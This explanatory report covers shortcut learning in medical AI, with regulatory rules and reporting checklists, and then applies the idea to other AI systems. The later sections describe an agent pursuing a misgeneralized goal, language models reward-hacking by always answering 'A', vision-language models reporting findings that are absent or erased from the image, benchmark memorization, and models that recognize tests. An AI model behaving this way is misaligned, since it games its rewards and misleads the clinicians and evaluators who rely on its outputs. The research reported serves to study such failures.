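The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, mostly through a procedure called 510(k). The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already on the US market. Equivalence is weak evidence that the new device avoids shortcuts if the companies tested both devices on data with the same confounding.

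Some binding rules for particular types of device do address confounding. The federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2080, which covers software that flags urgent scans for a radiologist, requires test data with enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each one. Its examples include subgroups defined by clinically relevant confounders and by how the images were acquired. Separate results for each scanner would expose a model like the one in the two-hospital example.

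The FDA's broader guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft. It was issued on January 7, 2025 and is labeled "Not for Implementation", and even the final version will be nonbinding. The draft nevertheless describes shortcut learning clearly. According to MedTech Dive, it gives the example of a model that has learned features of a particular scanner or clinical site. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* adds that the draft counts reliance on correlations with no biologically plausible mechanism as bias.

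That goes further than the reporting checklists because it covers what the model uses as well as its accuracy. But plausibility is a lenient standard, since Kim and colleagues had a plausible biological explanation for their suspicious autism result.

The draft recommends that companies describe how they collected and annotated their data, how they established the correct diagnosis, and how they kept the training and test data independent. They should also report the demographics of the people in the data. This information would help a reviewer find leakage and some kinds of confounding.

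For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version of the draft guidance on its B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

The law exempts software from FDA review if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A company selling a voice app that tracks "vocal energy" might therefore need no evidence about disease, but the same model sold as a test for depression would count as a medical device.

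### Changes and monitoring after release

An AI model may change after the FDA has reviewed it. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on these plans.

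If a plan requires developers to test each update only on the original test data, they could miss differences like those D'Amour and colleagues found between retrained models on images from a new camera. They would be more likely to catch such differences if the plan required separate results for each type of device, including one that was not in the training data.

All device makers must report adverse events, but shortcuts may produce few reports, because when a model misses a disease, the doctor may discover it months later and have no reason to blame the software. The Congressional Research Service describes continuing disagreement about whether the FDA needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use. The FDA asked for public comments in September 2025 on how to measure the devices' performance in practice, and Congress has since ordered it to report on whether its existing authority is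 sufficient.

### What the European Union requires

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs a diagnosis needs approval from a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before sale. The manufacturer must evaluate the clinical evidence and keep collecting data on safety and performance after release. The regulation doesn't set a minimum number of hospitals for testing an AI model.

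The EU's AI Act classes medical devices that need this kind of outside review as high-risk and adds duties for them. Article 10 requires companies to document how they collected their data and where it came from, and to examine it for biases that could affect health. The data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the places and conditions in which people will use the system. The act also defines test data as data for an independent evaluation. It requires a plan for monitoring the system after release and, where appropriate, information about its performance in specific groups.

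The duty to document where data came from is especially relevant to shortcuts, because a company that traced each recording to a clinic and a device could check whether the clinic or the device predicted the diagnosis. But it could comply with the duty without publishing that analysis.

None of these high-risk duties applied to medical devices in late 2026. The act, as adopted in 2024, had them start on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2, 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a category of products that most of the high-risk rules do not cover directly.

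### What companies disclose

The public often learns little about how companies tested a device. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices authorized in the US between 2015 and 2020. The public summaries for 93 of them (72%) did not report testing at more than one site, and only 17 (13%) mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

Disclosure still seemed poor when Windecker and colleagues looked at 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). The summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, about 29% gave data by sex and 23% covered age groups.

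These figures measure only public disclosure. Companies may have given the FDA more information, but a hospital choosing between two products usually has only the public summary. Data on sex and age are also not enough to find most acquisition shortcuts. A summary could report equal accuracy for men and women and still leave out that all the healthy participants came from a different clinic than the patients.

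### Five failures, tested against the items

The table applies the standards to five cases from earlier sections. An item exposes a shortcut if following the item would have produced a result that looked wrong, such as a much lower score. It merely discloses the shortcut if a reader would have had to notice the problem in the description.

| Failure | Would have exposed it | Would only have disclosed it |
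|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's model that works on silence | None | STARD-AI 13 and 14: devices and acquisition |
| Parkinson's voice model that recognizes people | PROBAST+AI 4.5: no leakage | TRIPOD+AI 12a: how researchers split the data |
| COVID-19 audio model that benefits from recruitment | Partly, PROBAST+AI 1.3: representative participants | STARD-AI 8: how researchers found people |
| Pneumonia model that recognizes the hospital | TRIPOD+AI 23b: results for each hospital | TRIPOD+AI 20b: cases from each source |
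| Sepsis model that follows doctors' suspicions | PROBAST+AI 2.4, read strictly: inputs available in time | TRIPOD+AI 9b: when researchers measured the inputs |

The Parkinson's case is the clearest success, because researchers would have to use a subject-wise split to answer "yes" to question 4.5. The pneumonia case is nearly as clear, because the separate results were much lower than the pooled one. But under item 23b, researchers report differences between hospitals only if they examined them, so a team that never looked could leave them out.

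The other cases depend more on the person applying the standard. A representative sample would have weakened the link between symptoms and infection in the COVID-19 study without removing it, because infection does cause symptoms. For the sepsis model, an assessor could argue that blood culture orders were available because they were in the record when the model made its prediction. The answer is "no" only if the model is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis.

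No item on these lists requires a negative control. With full compliance, readers would have learned which microphones the Alzheimer's researchers used, but not that the model worked on silence. Requiring researchers to retrain the model on inputs with the signs of disease removed would fill this gap with little effort, at least for data such as speech, where those signs are fairly easy to remove.

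### Better reports or better models

Critics can fairly object that checklists improve papers more than they improve models. Collins and colleagues, who developed TRIPOD+AI, say the checklist doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, and they tell readers to use PROBAST to judge quality.

Many researchers don't follow the checklists closely, either. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) reviewed 152 studies of machine learning models for diagnosis or prognosis, and the median paper reported 39% of the applicable items in the original TRIPOD checklist. Their review predates TRIPOD+AI. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) describes a new tool for scoring compliance with the updated version. The length of the checklists may also discourage researchers from using them. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the number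 of items as a limitation of STARD-AI and notes that its effect depends on adoption by researchers, journals and regulators.

Poor reporting also makes it harder to judge bias. The review *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST, partly because many of the included studies did not report details such as safeguards against leakage. The reviewers expected that a full assessment with the AI version would mostly measure missing information. A study with no leakage and one with severe leakage would then both get the answer "no information".

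A completed checklist may reveal little about quality. Researchers filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for one acoustic study by listing where each piece of information appears in their paper. They left nine of the 48 entries blank, including those for the planned sample size, the analysis of errors and bias, and the availability of data and code. Some of these may not have applied, or the information may be elsewhere. The other 39 entries show where the paper discusses each subject, but readers must judge for themselves what it says.

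Still, good reporting has helped other researchers find shortcuts. For example, Pigoli and colleagues' table of infected and uninfected people by recruitment route made the confounding in the COVID-19 study easy to see. A reporting rule could require such a table, with the diagnosis in the columns and each site, device and recruitment route in the rows. This would do more to expose shortcuts than most existing items. The table would take up less than a page, and researchers could fill it in before training a model.

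## What carries over to other AI systems

In the two-hospital example, testing on held-out patients could not show whether a model used the lung sign or the scanner. The same problem arises outside medicine whenever an intended rule and an unintended one both fit the training data and do equally well on the test. Developers of game-playing agents, chatbots and coding tools face it too.

### A coin at the end of the level

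Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, to choose actions that earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, so going to the coin and going to the right end earned the same reward. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right end.

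In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different objective from the one its makers rewarded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this to shortcut learning, but with the shortcut in the agent's objective.

A raw score can make the failure look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5% because an agent can run into the coin by accident. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it.

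Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough. Adding a few exceptions would help less in the two-hospital example, where a fifth of the patients already break the link between hospital and disease. This is because a model that uses the lung sign still scores better if it also uses the scanner, whereas an agent that always goes to the coin gains nothing from also using the coin's usual position.

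### Language models that learn to answer "A"

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice versions of school math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

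On 135 new questions with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions it answered with A rose from 26% to 94%. Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, the estimated rate of this was 66% of answers when another language model judged them and 19% when measured by a simple search for the correct number, so the true rate is uncertain.

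The researchers then trained the models further on shuffled questions, with uneven results. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of questions about other subjects. A developer who retested a model only on math could miss a remaining bias. But choosing one letter is much simpler than pursuing an objective, so the experiment provides little evidence about how dangerous such failures might be.

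*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links goal misgeneralization to emergent misalignment, where training a language model on a narrow subject makes it misbehave much more broadly. The resemblance is looser when the training data contain harmful advice, because researchers are then training the model to behave badly, and the surprise is how far the behavior spreads. The training examples in the coin and option-A experiments rewarded only correct behavior.

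### Medical questions without the image

General-purpose models that accept text and images can use the wording of the question as a shortcut, which an ordinary X-ray classifier cannot do. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions from two medical journals. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on one journal's questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the other's.

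They then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, where guessing would give 20%. Its score without the image fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, which suggests the original options supplied clues or helped it recall the question. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer. A low score in this kind of negative control may therefore reflect refusals, and doesn't prove that a model uses the image when it has one.

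In another test, Gu and colleagues changed the images in 40 questions so that an option that had been wrong became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used many of the new images.

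*MIRAGE* trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, this model outperformed leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions therefore contained enough clues for a high score, whether or not the other models relied on them.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, said yes every time it answered, whatever the X-ray showed. Four systems, one of them an image-only classifier, did respond to the X-ray. But when the researchers substituted an X-ray from a patient for whom the opposite answer was right, these systems left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems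 scored 50% to 73%, compared with 82% and 86% for two radiologists.

A model can also base its diagnosis on a description of the patient instead of an image. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, told three models that an image was attached when there was none. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it declined every time. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient tested, including sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 responses for a 32-year-old Black man. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined.

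These diagnoses partly match real differences in who gets each disease, so Vohra could not tell whether they came from bias in the training data or from reasonable estimates of risk. Either way, a diagnosis should not appear without an image. In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its explanation that the image was missing but still filled in the diagnosis field, so software that read only that field would have recorded melanoma.

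### Erasing only the lesion

Newer models seem better at noticing a missing image, but they still report findings that are no longer visible. In November 2026, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues published *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, which tested nine commercial models. They used software to erase lesions from 219 images, including colonoscopy frames, X-rays and brain scans. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact.

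None of the nine models reported a finding on a plain gray image. The table shows how four of them did on the other images.

| Model | Correct when the lesion was present | Reported the lesion after its erasure | Reported a finding on unedited images without a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
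| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |

The control edits help to distinguish models that use the lesion from models that merely react to editing. Gemini 4 Argon answered "absent" or declined to decide on 58.9% of the erased images and about 12% of the control images. This difference of 47 percentage points was the largest among the nine models. The smallest was 27 points, so all nine used the lesion to some extent.

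The figures for erased lesions are probably too high, because some erasures were incomplete. Medical specialists checked 36 of the erasures and accepted only 20 as free of the finding. On those 20, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Also, some questions asked about any abnormality, so "yes" could be correct if the image showed a second one.

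Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on edited images to correct the problem, after which it marked only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present. But it was no better than the original model at distinguishing unedited colonoscopy frames with a polyp from frames without one, taken from the same patients. The training had improved results on the researchers' test but not on the natural images the test was meant to represent. Adding unedited images to the training data improved the model's results, including at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

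### A coding benchmark that lost its value

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests check its code changes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The three models it examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem description for some tasks.

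This is leakage, much like having the same patient in the training and test sets. In one case, the automated tests required a parameter that the problem description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from information about the software's release notes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". It describes how the research group deletes each project's later history so that models cannot look up the human solution, but this cannot remove what a model remembers from training.

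OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, while memorization raises them. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good code either. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of the original projects review code that had passed, and reported that the maintainers would not accept many of the changes.

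### Where the analogy weakens

Doctors can often check a diagnosis with a biopsy or laboratory test that does not depend on the model. No comparable test can establish whether an AI system has adopted its developers' intentions or values, so developers often rely on people's judgments of its behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that, even when every training label is correct, this leaves it unclear whether a system has learned to give the true answer or the answer its evaluator would give. The two answers differ only when the evaluator is wrong, which is when the evaluator is least able to notice. Training a skin cancer model on doctors' readings creates the same ambiguity, but a biopsy can resolve it.

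The contrast is not absolute. Autism and depression have no laboratory test, and some AI outputs, such as computer-checked proofs, are easy to verify.

Medical researchers can also test a model at a new hospital before doctors there rely on it. Developers of a general-purpose agent can test it in new settings too, but they may not be able to safely recreate the situations that worry them most, such as one where the agent could cause serious harm unnoticed. Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong objective may do more damage than an incompetent one.

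Unlike an X-ray classifier, a capable language model may recognize a test and behave differently, so good results might not carry over to ordinary use. On the coding problem with the unmentioned parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This shows that a model can take the test into account, though it is not evidence of deception, since programmers also expect tests.

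A model's accuracy can also depend on what it is told about a test. In *MIRAGE*, naming the benchmark raised the models' accuracy, while telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on most kinds of question. The result of a negative control can therefore depend on its wording. A probe might show that a model has recognized a test, but, as with scanners, it would not show whether the model uses that information.

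### Larger models and broader data

Some researchers expect shortcuts to become less of a problem as models grow and learn from more varied data. The larger Qwen2.5 models in Mishra and colleagues' experiment stayed accurate even though the correct answer had always been A during training. In *JMed48k* (2026), a study of Japanese medical licensing questions, proprietary models given the images corrected many more answers than they newly got wrong. Specialized medical models did no better than chance when the answer choices appeared only in the image. *IMCBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 used skin images most actively in its reasoning about safety, and suggests that larger models extract more from images. But comparing models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of size.

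The type of training data may also matter. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that training on images paired with medical descriptions shifted a network's attention from the background to lesions and improved its accuracy. Their attention maps have the same limitations as other heat maps.

Other results suggest that larger or newer models are not necessarily more reliable. Llama 3.1-8B was the second-largest model in the option-A experiment, yet its accuracy collapsed. In the erased-lesion study, Gemini 4 Argon did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than GPT-6 Sol, reporting 58.9% of the erased lesions compared with 51.6%.

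More data help only if they include enough cases where the shortcut fails. The agent in the 2023 CoinRun replication trained on 100,000 levels and still ignored the coin, because the coin was at the right end of every level. Web data may contain many exceptions to common associations, but they are unlikely to show that one hospital used a particular scanner mostly for its sickest patients.
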